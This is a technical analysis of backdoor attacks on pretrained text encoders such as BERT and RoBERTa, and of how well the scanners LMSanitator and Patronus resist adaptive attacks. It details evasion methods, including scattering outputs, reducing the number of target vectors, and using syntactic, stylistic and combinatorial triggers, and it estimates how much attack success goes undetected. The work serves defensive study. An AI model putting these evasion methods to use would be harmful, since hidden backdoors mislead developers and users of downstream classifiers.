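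| Attack | Penalty level | Accuracy on clean articles | Attack success rate | Targeted success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1 (weakest) | 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| POR | 2 | 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| POR | 3 | 89% | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| POR | 4 | 88% | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| POR | 5 | 85% | 21% | 10% | 0% |
| BToP | 1 (weakest) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BToP | 2 | 87% | 99% | 91% | 93% |
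| BToP | 3 | 87% | 86% | 52% | 63% |
| BToP | 4 | 85% | 32% | 14% | 0% |
| BToP | 5 | 82% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

Little changes up to POR's second level. Between the second and fourth levels, the attack success rate falls from 99% to 41%, and the number of models LMSanitator flags drops from all 30 to one. The attacker can evade the scanner completely, but by then the POR backdoor changes the label of only a fifth of the articles.

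The penalty also makes the encoder perform worse on ordinary tasks. In the main experiments, a classifier on a clean RoBERTa-base reached 92.6% on AG News, so the POR models that begin to escape detection are about four points behind. A developer could notice the gap by building the same classifier on the original RoBERTa-base, but a comparable clean encoder may not exist if the attacker claims to have trained something new. The BToP models start lower, at 88%, which matches earlier results with P-tuning, where the clean encoder reached 88.9%, although Wei and colleagues say they used P-tuning v2 here. BToP also loses about four points from that starting level by the time it escapes detection completely.

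Targeted success falls faster than overall success. Wei and colleagues interpret this as a loss of control, where a targeted attack starts to cause more or less random errors. That's probably true in part, but the any-one rule also raises the overall rate, while the targeted rate describes a single trigger. The gap between the two rates would therefore grow even if the triggers only became weaker and still produced the intended label whenever they worked. We can't tell from the published figures whether the triggers became weaker, less predictable, or both.

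#### Why detection holds up for so long

LMSanitator's entropy limit is strict, so it's a little surprising that it still caught all 30 POR models at the second level. Entropy treats the outputs for 32 sentences as shares of a total. If each share differs from an equal one by a proportion εᵢ, and the differences are small, then

$$H\approx\ln 32-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\varepsilon^2}$$

where the bar stands for the average over the sentences. In the main detection test, the limit for RoBERTa-base was 3.449, and the maximum is 3.466. A typical deviation of about 18% is enough to cross that gap. If the program converts outputs to shares with exponentials, as is usual, this corresponds to a spread of about 0.18 around target values of plus or minus one.

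The scanner probably still works because it can adjust seven embeddings freely and isn't limited to the attacker's trigger. It may find a combination that collapses the outputs more tightly than the real trigger does. To evade it, the attacker would have to loosen the collapse for every such combination the search can reach. Wei and colleagues didn't compare how tightly the scanner's combination and the real trigger collapse the outputs, so this is a guess.

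When attackers scatter their outputs, a defender could relax the entropy limit. But that would cause more false positives, and LMSanitator already flags about one in nine clean RoBERTa-base models with the strict limit.

Outputs can also scatter unintentionally, which affects the check on incoming texts. Wei and colleagues describe cases in their main experiments where the sign patterns of triggered texts vary widely in how closely they match the target vector. A POR backdoor in RoBERTa-large, tested on restaurant reviews with one to five stars, seems to be one of these cases. It succeeded 86.7% of the time without the check and 23.6% with it, even though the check had the full list of target vectors. On most other tasks, the check reduced POR's success rate to less than 10%.

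### Hiding the outputs among clean ones

The second test weakens displacement. Wei and colleagues penalised the Wasserstein distance between triggered and clean outputs, an idea borrowed from earlier work on image backdoors. This distance measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The encoder, task and number of models were the same as before.

| Attack | Penalty level | Accuracy on clean articles | Attack success rate | Targeted success rate | Detection rate |
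|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1 (weakest) | 92.2% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| POR | 2 | 91.8% | 98% | 91% | 97% |
| POR | 3 | 91.5% | 83% | 54% | 87% |
| POR | 4 | 91.8% | 40% | 28% | 60% |
| POR | 5 | 91.1% | 27% | 11% | 40% |
| POR | 6 | 91.9% | 9% | 5% | 0% |
| BToP | 1 (weakest) | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BToP | 2 | 88.6% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| BToP | 3 | 88.5% | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| BToP | 4 | 88.6% | 84% | 61% | 77% |

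Accuracy on clean articles hardly changes, so comparing it with the original encoder's would reveal nothing. For POR, though, moving the outputs towards the clean ones works much less well than scattering them. Scattered models with 41% success escaped 29 times out of 30, while models with 40% success whose outputs had moved towards the clean ones escaped only 12 times. This makes sense if the outputs stay collapsed as they move, because the search can still detect them until they get too close to the clean outputs, and by then they can't change many labels either. At the last level, POR's success falls to 9%. Some of that may not come from the backdoor, since inserting several odd words in turn will change the label of a few borderline articles even with a clean encoder.

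BToP barely reacts. Its success stays at 100% for three levels, and Wei and colleagues suspect that this has to do with the way each attack measures its distance from the target vector. POR uses the squared distance and BToP the distance itself. A simplified calculation supports them. Let r be the distance from the target and let the penalty pull outwards with a constant force g. The two attacks then minimise

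$$r^2-g\,r\qquad\text{and}\qquad r-g\,r$$

The first expression is smallest at r = g/2, so even a weak penalty moves the outputs a little. The second is smallest at r = 0 when g is below 1, so the outputs stay on the target until the penalty is strong enough. This fits the scattering test, where BToP needed a far stronger penalty than POR.

Wei and colleagues didn't test BToP with penalties strong enough to show where the trade-off ends. At the strongest penalty they tried, the backdoor still succeeded 84% of the time, and 7 of 30 models went undetected.

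It's also unclear exactly what the penalty compares. The printed formula measures the distance between "two distribution vectors", apparently the encoder's outputs for a text with and without the trigger. An attacker who keeps each triggered text's output near its normal output is undoing the backdoor. But triggered texts could also blend in as a group if each had an output that would be normal for some other text. LMSanitator would then have to detect them solely by how far their outputs had moved from those of the original texts, and this test may not have required that.

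### How much success goes undetected

A high success rate is of no use to the attacker if the scanner catches the encoder, and neither is an undetected backdoor that doesn't work. To combine the two, one can multiply the success rate by the share of models that the scanner missed. At the third level of the POR scattering test, this gives 78% × 15/30 = 39%. At the fourth level, it's 41% × 29/30 = 40%. For the intended label, the results are 38% × 15/30 = 19% and 18% × 29/30 = 17%. The highest values in the four series are:

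| Test | Undetected success, any wrong label | Undetected success, intended label |
|---|---|---|
| POR, outputs scattered | 40% | 19% |
| BToP, outputs scattered | 32% | 19% |
| POR, outputs moved towards clean ones | 16% | 11% |
| BToP, outputs moved towards clean ones | 20% | 14% |

At the weakest penalty, LMSanitator flagged every model, so the product is zero for both attacks. Wei and colleagues don't calculate this product themselves.

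The multiplication assumes that the missed models work as well as the detected ones. The missed models may well be weaker, since the scanner should find a tight collapse more easily. At POR's third level, the true figure could be between 28% and 50%. The 40% at the fourth level is much more certain, because LMSanitator detected only one model there.

A bigger uncertainty is what happens between those two levels, where nothing was measured. Success falls from 78% to 41%, and the share of missed models rises from half to nearly all. If both change steadily, the product of the two peaks at about 44%. It could approach 75% if nearly all models were already missed while success was still near 78%. That isn't very likely, but the 40% is only the best result among five settings, and an attacker looking for the best compromise would test many more.

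An attacker who scans models privately before publishing has even better odds, because they can discard every model that LMSanitator flags. The detection rate then determines only how many models they need to make. At POR's third level, half the models pass, and a model that passes should have a success rate near 78%. BToP works even better for this attacker in the second test, where 3 of 30 models passed at its second level and the backdoor still produced the intended label 99% of the time. Ten attempts would be enough on average, or roughly five hours of training and scanning on the graphics card that Wei and colleagues used.

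This strategy works only if the buyer's scan gives the same result as the attacker's. Wei and colleagues don't report whether the models that the scan missed pass again with different random seeds and clean sentences. If those models don't pass again, a buyer could easily defeat the strategy by scanning several times with new seeds and sentences.

### Is "robust" the right word?

Wei and colleagues write in their introduction that LMSanitator "is also robust to adaptive attacks". They argue that evading detection makes the attack lose its purpose. In the scattering test, the detection rate was at least 50% for POR models with a targeted success rate of 38% or more, and at least 63% for BToP models with a targeted success rate of 52% or more.

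This conclusion is fair for some attackers. Someone who wants a news classifier to file articles under one particular topic, and who publishes a single encoder without scanning it first, gets at best 19% in these tests. They would probably give up or look for another method.

A spam filter has two labels, so any error on a spam message gives the sender the label they want. Much of the argument relies on the distinction between targeted success and any error, which disappears for the spam sender. The AG News figures don't carry over directly to a task with two labels, but the 40% is a better guide to this attacker's prospects than the 19%. The same is true for a saboteur who just wants the classifier to make mistakes.

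The choice of encoder also makes the scanner look better, because it finds ordinary backdoors far more reliably in RoBERTa-base than in RoBERTa-large. Nobody has measured the detection rate for a RoBERTa-large backdoor with scattered outputs, and each setting on RoBERTa-base involved only 30 models, so there is a fair amount of sampling error. "Hard to evade on RoBERTa-base" would be closer to the evidence than "robust", and even that holds only if the attacker can't scan models first and choose ones that pass.

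Evading the scan may weaken the attack less on image encoders. Feng and colleagues evaded DECREE by scattering the outputs for triggered inputs, and the attack still succeeded 69.9% of the time, down from 99.9%.

### Patronus and the fixed threshold

Zhao and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks against the regularities that Patronus relies on. The first two types, Type-1 and Type-2, succeeded so rarely that the team measured Patronus's detection rate only for a third type.

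It's reasonable not to worry about a backdoor that doesn't work, but scattering doesn't always destroy the attack. In the scattering test on LMSanitator, POR and BToP also had low success rates at the strongest penalty. The dangerous models were in the middle, with a weaker penalty and a partial collapse. Without detection rates for Type-1 and Type-2, we can't tell whether Patronus has such a middle range or how wide it is.

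Its thresholds suggest that it could. Patronus counts a word as a trigger only if the outputs of different sentences with that word have a similarity above 0.9. To see what this demands, split each output into a part that all triggered sentences share and a part that belongs to the sentence alone. If the outputs have length 1 and the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another, the similarity between two outputs equals the square of the shared part's length:

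$$\cos(v_i,v_j)=a^2,\qquad v_i=a\,u+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;r_i$$

Here u is the shared direction and rᵢ the individual one. Zhao and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.99 in a backdoored BERT, which puts every output within about 6 degrees of the shared direction. At 0.9 the angle is about 18 degrees. A backdoor with a similarity of 0.88 would fail the test for a trigger. Its outputs would still be much closer together than those of a clean BERT, where sentences with the same inserted word have a similarity of about 0.65. Whether a classifier would still give them all the same label depends on its margin, and nobody has measured that.

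If a trigger collapses the outputs only loosely, LMSanitator can partly compensate by searching for embeddings that collapse them more tightly. Patronus is more limited because it tests actual words. If the attacker's own trigger falls just short of 0.9, Patronus has to find another word that works better, or it will pass the encoder as clean.

The displacement threshold also leaves a gap. It requires a triggered sentence to have a similarity below 0.4 to its original, but ordinary sentences in the backdoored BERT had an average similarity of 0.69 to one another. A trigger that replaced every sentence's vector with that of one typical sentence would therefore produce a complete collapse and still miss the threshold by a wide margin. Such a backdoor would control the labels less well than one with a remote target vector, since typical sentences don't all sit deep inside one class. The low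 success of Type-1 and Type-2 may reflect this difficulty.

A defender could move both thresholds closer to the values of a clean encoder, but this would produce more false positives. Zhao and colleagues tested no clean encoders, so their results can't be used to estimate how many. It would help a buyer to know how often clean encoders produce words with a similarity between 0.65 and 0.9, and how often backdoors trained to stay in that range succeed.

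## Does the number or arrangement of target vectors matter?

An attacker can also leave the collapse intact and change the number or arrangement of target vectors in the encoder. Each target vector gives an inversion search another place to converge, so an encoder with fewer of them should be harder to flag. But attackers plant several because they can't know which label each one will produce, so with fewer vectors they may not get the label they want.

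### The odds of reaching a label

Suppose a task has four labels, and each target vector is equally likely to get any of them, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k vectors gets the label the attacker wants is then

$$P(k)=1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{k}$$

This gives 25% for one vector, 44% for two and 82% for six. In a task with two labels, such as spam filtering, the chances are 50%, 75% and 98%.

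Treating the vectors' labels as independent is a simplification, and an attacker can do better by arranging the vectors well. If two vectors are exact opposites and the constants in the classifier head are small, they almost never get the same label. This raises the 44% to 50% and the 75% to nearly 100%.

Hand-picked vectors often do worse than independent ones, though. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted six triggers in BERT, fine-tuned it on the four topics of AG News, and counted a label as covered if at least one trigger produced it at least 90% of the time. Six independent vectors would cover 3.3 of the four labels on average, but POR's corner layout covered three and its staircase layout only two. With three triggers, independent vectors would cover both labels of a two-label task three times out of four. By the same 90% standard, the corner layout covered both labels in three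 of six such tasks, and the staircase layout in one. Neither layout covered both labels on the Enron spam collection. The formula therefore probably overestimates how many labels an attacker who uses POR would cover.

Descriptions of the layouts aren't always reliable either. Wei and colleagues call their six POR vectors orthogonal, but they build each vector from four constant blocks, and at most four such vectors can be orthogonal to one another.

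### LMSanitator with one or two vectors

Wei and colleagues tested whether fewer vectors help an attacker by planting one or two POR vectors in each encoder and running LMSanitator. They made 30 encoders for each combination of vector count and trigger type, where the trigger was either a single word or a phrase of two or three words. The last column of the table comes from their main detection test, which mixed one-word and two-word triggers.

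| Encoder | One vector, word | One vector, phrase | Two vectors, words | Two vectors, phrases | Six vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 80% | 83% | 93% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97% | 97% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| BERT-large | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of target vectors makes no difference on BERT. On RoBERTa-base, LMSanitator missed at most three of 30 encoders, with no consistent trend as the number of vectors increased. Only RoBERTa-large shows the expected pattern of fewer misses with more vectors. With words and phrases combined, LMSanitator missed 13 of 60 encoders with one vector (22%), 7 of 60 with two (12%) and 2 of 30 with six (7%). These samples are small, so detecting 23 of 30 encoders, for example, is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

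Adding target vectors reduces misses much more slowly than it would if each vector gave the search an independent and equally good chance of success. In that case, a second vector would cut misses from 22% to about 5%, and six vectors would cut them to almost zero. Some RoBERTa-large encoders are probably hard to search however many vectors they contain.

Trigger phrases were slightly easier to detect than single words. Wei and colleagues suggest that part of a long trigger may be enough to set off the backdoor, which would give the search more ways to succeed.

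A defender can respond by searching for longer. The basic search converges in about one of every 20 attempts. At that rate, 30 attempts would succeed 79% of the time, very close to the 78% in this test, and 60 attempts would succeed 95% of the time but take about half an hour instead of 16 minutes. The 95% estimate is optimistic if some encoders are much harder to search than others, as the slow decline suggests.

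Wei and colleagues don't report how well these backdoors worked, so we have to estimate the disadvantage to the attacker from the probabilities above. Multiplying the chance of reaching the wanted label by the share of RoBERTa-large encoders that LMSanitator missed gives about 5% in a four-label task, whether the attacker plants one, two or six vectors. Planting fewer vectors makes the backdoor harder to detect, but this almost exactly offsets the loss of choice. In a two-label task, the result is 11% for one vector, 9% for two and 7% for six, so a spam sender gains a little from planting fewer.

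A saboteur gains more from using a single vector, with an undetected success rate of 16%, against 7% with six. In a balanced four-label task, a single vector that always works mislabels three quarters of the articles, because only those that already belong under its label stay correct. An attacker who scans privately can also keep only the encoders that pass, about one in five in this case, although it's again unclear whether those would pass the buyer's scan.

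### Rejecting an encoder and cleaning it

Finding one real target vector is enough to reject an encoder, but cleaning the encoder requires finding all of them. This is because LMSanitator's check on incoming texts misses any trigger whose vector isn't on its list.

If a search recovers each of k vectors independently with probability r, then

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-r)^k,\qquad P(\text{all})=r^k$$

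Wei and colleagues recovered 94.8% of target vectors in their long search. At that rate, the search would almost certainly find at least one vector in an encoder with six, but would have only a 73% chance of finding all six. With fifteen vectors, the chance of finding them all drops to 45%. An encoder with more target vectors is therefore easier to reject, since finding one is enough, but harder to clean, since all of them must be found.

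Planting many triggers also has little effect on accuracy. When Du and colleagues planted fifteen triggers in BERT, accuracy on six two-label tasks fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, and it rose slightly on three of them.

#### Vectors that nobody planted

The developer also can't easily tell when the list is complete, because the search returns some vectors that the attacker never chose. Wei and colleagues traced one of them by putting two triggers into the same text. The encoder's output was a blend of the two target vectors and closely resembled the unexplained vector from the search. Zhao and colleagues found extra triggers in encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa and tentatively explain them the same way.

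This makes sense if the attacker trains with one trigger per text, as Du and colleagues do. The training then doesn't determine the output for a text with two triggers, and the encoder may produce a blend of the two target vectors. Six triggers form 15 pairs, two form one pair, and a single trigger forms none, so the number of possible blends grows much faster than the number of triggers. This may be another reason why encoders with many target vectors are easier to flag.

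LMSanitator's comparison with PICCOLO included a RoBERTa-large with six planted vectors. The search converged four times in 20 attempts but found only one real target vector. The other three results must have been repeats or vectors that nobody planted. This doesn't affect the verdict on the encoder, since any vector that passes the filters counts.

The number or arrangement of target vectors may matter when LMSanitator checks incoming texts. Two orthogonal vectors made of plus and minus ones have the same sign in half their dimensions. In the other half, an even blend of the two would be close to zero, so its signs could be plus or minus. The blend would match each planted vector on about 75% of signs, below the 80% at which LMSanitator treats a text as triggered. A developer who deletes unplanted vectors, such as this blend, from the list as false finds could let texts with two triggers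 through, so it's safer to keep them.

### Making different triggers alike

An attacker can keep several triggers and move their target vectors closer together. This undermines the third regularity Patronus relies on, that different triggers lead to clearly separate outputs. Zhao and colleagues call this the Type-3 attack and tested it on BERT-base with single-token triggers. It rarely succeeded with NeuBA, but with POR it was the only one of their three adaptive attacks that kept working well.

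They gave the added penalty a weight λ between 0.1 and 1. At λ = 0.7, POR's triggers succeeded on about 88% of texts in a Twitter task, 100% in AG News, nearly 100% in restaurant reviews and 62% to 63% in the Enron collection. Accuracy on clean texts stayed within one percentage point of a clean encoder's. On three of the four tasks, the triggers succeeded more often than those of the ordinary POR backdoors in their main experiments, so the penalty doesn't seem to weaken individual triggers.

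Patronus found fewer of them at this setting, with a recall of 75% for both the staircase and the corner layout. At λ = 0.3, recall was 91.67% for the staircase and 100% for the corners. Recall for the corners was also 100% at λ = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues report an overall recall of 91.67%. If that is the plain average of the ten settings, recall at the strongest penalty must have averaged at least 87.5%, so recall doesn't simply fall as the penalty gets stronger.

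Recall here is the share of triggers found, not the share of encoders flagged. The percentages fit counts out of twelve, which would be two encoders with six triggers each. In that case, at 75% recall Patronus missed three triggers and found at least three in each encoder, which would have made both encoders easy to reject. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many encoders they flagged in this test, but nothing in the results suggests that Type-3 escapes detection.

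Patronus remains effective because it uses the separation between triggers only to guide its search, not in its final test. If two candidates are both real triggers with nearly the same output, each raises the other's contrastive loss, and the search may drop one of them. Patronus may still find the dropped trigger in a later round.

Retraining the encoder on the recovered triggers brought the success rate down to within about two percentage points of a clean encoder's, despite the 75% recall. The similar outputs may have helped the defender, because if several triggers lead to nearly the same vector, training the encoder to ignore some of them probably weakens the rest.

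Type-3 gives the attacker less choice of target label. Zhao and colleagues define success as the share of triggered texts that get the trigger's own target label, so six triggers could all score 100% and still produce the same label. They don't report how many different labels the Type-3 triggers reached. If the vectors merge completely, the attacker effectively has one vector and a 25% chance of getting the wanted label in a four-label task.

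Nobody has published a Type-3 test on LMSanitator. The closest available evidence is its results with one planted vector, although several triggers leading to the same vector might give the search more ways to reach it.

### Target vectors that aren't set by hand

UOR, the attack by Du and colleagues, sets its target vectors during training rather than in advance. It trains the encoder to gather each trigger's outputs into one cluster and to push the clusters away from one another and from the outputs for clean texts. The final positions of the clusters are the target vectors. A second version also uses optimisation to choose the trigger words. The table shows how many labels each attack covered after fine-tuning BERT, by the same 90% standard as before.

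| Task | Labels | Triggers | POR, staircase | POR, corners | UOR | UOR, optimised words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 10 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

With only three triggers, UOR covered both labels in five of the six two-label tasks, and the version with optimised words did so in all six. An attacker with well-spread vectors therefore needs fewer of them, and can more easily gain the small advantage of planting fewer. The spread isn't perfect, because the developer's tuning shifts the encoder's outputs in ways the attacker can't foresee. Under prompt-tuning, the version with optimised words did worse than plain UOR on SST-5 and DBpedia.

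UOR still fits the scanners' main assumptions, since each trigger collapses its texts into a tight cluster far from the clean ones. The clusters are also well separated, which should suit Patronus particularly well, and Patronus's search minimises the same contrastive loss that UOR uses in training. Three researchers worked on both papers, yet Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus only on NeuBA and POR. Du and colleagues tested UOR against a filter for unusual words and two ways of altering the encoder's weights, but not against a scanner.

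LMSanitator works without advance knowledge of what a target vector looks like, so it should be able to find learned ones. Its check on incoming texts may be less reliable for them, because a learned vector may have many values near zero, whose signs could change from text to text. POR's vectors consist of plus and minus ones, whose signs are stable.

Other attacks use the vectors of real inputs as targets. Du and colleagues describe BadCSE, an earlier attack that moves triggered texts to the vectors of sentences the attacker has selected. They argue that its success depends entirely on which sentences are selected and that it doesn't carry over to arbitrary tasks. The vector of a real input can lie among the clean ones, so this kind of attack reduces displacement but not collapse.

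The attack in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is based on "embedding indistinguishability", which suggests the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues say that it optimises the triggers and the encoder in two separate stages and covers only vision tasks. They didn't test Patronus against it.

An attacker could go further and use a distributed target, where one trigger sends different texts to several distant points. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report testing their scanner on such a backdoor. The scattering test on LMSanitator comes closest, but it only loosened the outputs around a single vector. A distributed target could evade the collapse tests of both scanners, and we don't know how often their searches would still find something.

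Using several target vectors would give the attacker less control, because each vector gets its own label. With two independent vectors and four labels, the chance that both get the wanted label is one in sixteen, compared with one in four for a single vector. This matters less to an attacker who only wants errors, since any mixture of wrong labels will do.

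## What if the trigger is a sentence structure, a style or a combination of words?

The text backdoors discussed so far respond to a word or short phrase that the attacker inserts. An inserted word is convenient to search for because it sits in one place, takes up only a few tokens and has an embedding. LMSanitator uses all of these properties. In symbols, its block p of seven embeddings has to produce one abnormal vector v:

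$$f(x\oplus_s p)\approx v\quad\text{for all clean sentences }x\text{ and positions }s$$

For a trigger of up to three ordinary words, such a block almost certainly exists, because it can consist of the trigger's own embeddings and a few harmless ones. The search only has to find it. But if the trigger isn't an insertion, such a block may not exist.

The table gives an invented example for each of three other kinds of trigger.

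| Trigger | Clean sentence | Sentence with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic: a sentence structure | The soup was cold when it arrived. | When it arrived, the soup was cold. |
| Stylistic: a manner of writing | The waiter forgot our drinks. | Lo, the waiter hath forgotten our drinks. |
| Combinatorial: several words that must occur together | The train was late, so we had coffee. | The train was late, so we had coffee on the platform. |

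The syntactic trigger adds no words, so it has no embedding of its own. A style can affect every word in a text, so it has no fixed place and needn't be short. The combinatorial trigger in the last row is "coffee" together with "platform". Both words have embeddings, but they can be far apart, and neither has any effect alone.

### Common words as triggers

An attacker could also still insert words but choose ones that appear in ordinary text, which could weaken LMSanitator's distance loss. If a clean sentence already contained the trigger, its output would already be at the target vector, and inserting the trigger again would hardly move it.

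Wei and colleagues tested this idea with POR, assuming that the attacker knows how often each word appears in the defender's sentences. They made 30 backdoored models for each encoder and frequency band. The table shows how many of them LMSanitator detected.

| Encoder | Rare (below 0.01%) | Moderate (0.01% to 0.1%) | Frequent (above 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97% | 100% | 100% |
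| BERT-large | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| BERT-base | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Common triggers didn't help the attacker. Detection was lowest for rare words on RoBERTa-large, and Wei and colleagues suspect this is because rare words lie at the edge of the embedding space, far from where the search starts. With only 30 models per setting, the difference between 23 and 28 detections could also be due to chance. The rare-word column is identical to the earlier results for one-word triggers with a single target vector, so the two tests may have used the same models.

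This was a fairly weak test of the idea, though. A word that makes up 0.1% of a text has a 2.5% chance of appearing in a 25-word sentence, so on average fewer than one of the 32 sentences in a batch would contain it. The search can still use the other sentences. To weaken the distance loss, the attacker would need a word as common as "the", but Wei and colleagues couldn't get the attack to converge with a frequent word alone. An encoder can't behave normally on clean text and also react to a word that most clean text contains. Wei and colleagues combined frequent words into phrases instead, but a phrase is much rarer than the words in it.

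### SynGhost: sentence structures in an encoder

Attackers first used syntactic and stylistic triggers in finished classifiers, where they knew the task and could choose the label. In *SynGhost*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) planted syntactic triggers in an encoder without knowing the task. Their attack maps each of five sentence structures to its own cluster of output vectors. Training determines the positions of the clusters, as in UOR, and a frozen copy of the clean encoder provides the reference for normal behaviour, as in POR. An additional loss helps the encoder distinguish the structures.

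Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored BERT on 17 tasks. For each task, they measured how often a triggered text received the label associated with its trigger, averaged over the triggers. This rate averaged 93.6% across the tasks, and the lowest rate for any task was 85.2%. POR reached 80% on 11 tasks and NeuBA on three. The table shows some of the results, with the change in accuracy compared with a clean encoder.

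| Task | Labels | SynGhost success | POR success | SynGhost accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 2 | 92.69% | 80.83% | +0.04 |
| Lingspam (spam) | 2 | 86.45% | 53.05% | +0.25 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 96.98% | 96.01% | −0.93 |
| AG News (topics) | 4 | 99.95% | 59.62% | −1.49 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 5 | 93.01% | 72.04% | −5.58 |
| MNLI (inference) | 3 | 85.20% | 48.45% | −7.38 |
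| QNLI (question answering) | 2 | 91.50% | 84.10% | −18.96 |

The attack works well for the spam sender because accuracy on clean mail doesn't fall and the triggers cover both labels. In a two-label task, Cheng and colleagues' coverage score can't exceed 60% if all five triggers produce the same label, and SynGhost scored at least 80% in all 13 such tasks. Cheng and colleagues think the attack does better on long texts because a structure can appear in every sentence, while a single inserted word has less influence.

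On some other tasks, accuracy drops enough for a developer to notice. Cheng and colleagues attribute the biggest losses to the small number of weights they trained, and POR also lost 15 points on QNLI. They say that more computation shrinks the gap to 2.18 points on MRPC, one of the tasks with the biggest losses, and to 1.17 on QNLI. But the table they cite shows a loss of 1.25 points on MRPC and a gain of 2.41 on QNLI.

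In the main tests, they tuned the encoder only from its middle layers upwards. This probably helps the backdoor survive, since the lower layers stay as the attacker left them. The attack also works if the developer freezes the whole encoder, which is the case LMSanitator was built for. With prompt-tuning, its success rate was between 95.7% and 99.6% on six tasks.

A syntactic trigger takes the attacker more effort per message than an inserted word, because they have to rewrite the text without losing its meaning. A modern language model makes this easier. When Cheng and colleagues used one to rewrite 100 negative film reviews, the classifier labelled all of them positive. The rewritten reviews had an average perplexity of 49.2, compared with 47.8 for the originals. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so a filter for odd wording would have difficulty telling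 the rewritten reviews from the originals.

However, one of the structures is common in English. It is a prepositional phrase followed by a comma and a main clause, as in "In the morning, the shop opens." Some ordinary sentences may therefore set off the backdoor by accident. This could explain part of the accuracy loss, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how often it happens.

#### The defences in the SynGhost tests

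Cheng and colleagues tested SynGhost against three defences:

- maxEntropy, their own filter, alters an incoming text several times and measures how uncertain the classifier's answers are. On a task about offensive language, it reduced POR's success from 100% to 10%. It couldn't separate SynGhost's triggered texts from clean ones.
- ONION deletes words that make a text less fluent. On IMDB, SynGhost's triggers still succeeded between 75% and 98.75% of the time, while the older attacks lost 70 percentage points on average.
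- Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean text. SynGhost remained effective until 35% of the neurons were gone on IMDB and 45% on the offensive-language task. Removing half of them made the classifier too inaccurate to use.

Two of these filter incoming texts, and the third changes the weights without first testing whether the encoder has a backdoor, so none of them is a scanner. Cheng and colleagues cite the LMSanitator paper, but they didn't run LMSanitator or any other scanner on their encoders. SynGhost's detection rate is therefore unknown, and its success against word filters isn't evidence that it can evade a scanner.

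### What could the scanners still find?

Wei and colleagues call LMSanitator "inherently trigger-agnostic". This is true in that it doesn't need to know the trigger, but they tested it only on triggers of one to three words. The tests of Patronus also used only inserted words. We can therefore only infer how either scanner would handle the triggers below.

#### Sentence structures

SynGhost leaves representation collapse intact, so both scanners' main signal is still there. The uncertainty is whether an insertion can produce the collapsed outputs.

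There is some evidence that a few tokens can carry most of such a trigger. When Cheng and colleagues examined a triggered sentence, the backdoored BERT attended strongly to the opening word "when" and to the punctuation, and little to words such as "boring". If a few tokens do carry most of the trigger, seven freely adjustable embeddings may be able to imitate them.

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence against this. It studies "dynamic" triggers, such as structures and styles, whose wording changes from text to text. PICCOLO and a similar scanner, DBS, sometimes found words that had the same effect as a syntactic trigger, but only for certain clean sentences. With sentences chosen at random, the probability of reaching an 80% success rate was below 5%. Those scanners look for words in a finished classifier, so the result counts more against Patronus than against LMSanitator.

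Patronus would have to find a single word that collapses the outputs wherever Patronus inserts it. Inserting "when" in the middle of a sentence doesn't create the trigger's structure, so Patronus would probably succeed only if the encoder had learned to react to the word alone. LMSanitator has a better chance because it isn't limited to real words, but it also inserts its embeddings at random positions. A defender could try placing them at the start of each sentence, or splitting them between the start and the middle.

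A defender could also look for the trigger without inversion, by rewriting a few hundred clean sentences in each of many common structures, running them through the encoder and checking whether any structure makes the outputs nearly identical. A SynGhost encoder should fail this check if the attacker's structure is one of those tried. Cheng and colleagues don't test this.

LMSanitator's check on incoming texts might detect a triggered text if the search had recovered the right target vector. But there may be no short run of words that can be deleted to remove a sentence structure while keeping the meaning, so the developer would do better to block the text.

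#### Styles

A style is spread over more words than a structure, so an insertion has to imitate more of it. But the attacker's training may help the defender. If the encoder was trained only on fully rewritten texts and ordinary ones, that training didn't determine its output for a modern sentence with a few archaic words. Seven embeddings that resemble "thou" and "hath" might therefore be enough to set off the backdoor, and Patronus might find a single word, very typical of the style, that does the same. An attacker could prevent this by also training the encoder to behave normally on half-archaic texts, but that would make the trigger somewhat less reliable.

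#### Combinations of words

Combinations make the search itself harder. As a simple model, suppose the backdoor's response r is the product of its responses to two words, a and b:

$$r=h(a)\,h(b),\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial a}=h'(a)\,h(b)$$

While b is missing, h(b) is close to zero, and so is the gradient for a. A program that adjusts one word at a time therefore gets almost no indication that it's close. It can't easily try every combination either, because BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens contains about 466 million pairs, and even the 7,000 words in Patronus's dictionary form about 24 million.

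Patronus would probably miss a perfect combination however long it searched, because its final test inserts one word at a time. LMSanitator could find one in principle. It changes its seven embeddings together, so large steps and many restarts may get it past the flat region. It did find a blend of two POR triggers, but each also works alone, which gives the search a gradient to follow.

The encoder doesn't automatically ignore each word in the combination by itself, so the attacker has to make it do so. If part of the combination is enough to set off the backdoor, as may happen with long trigger phrases, both scanners can search for that part as an ordinary word or phrase.

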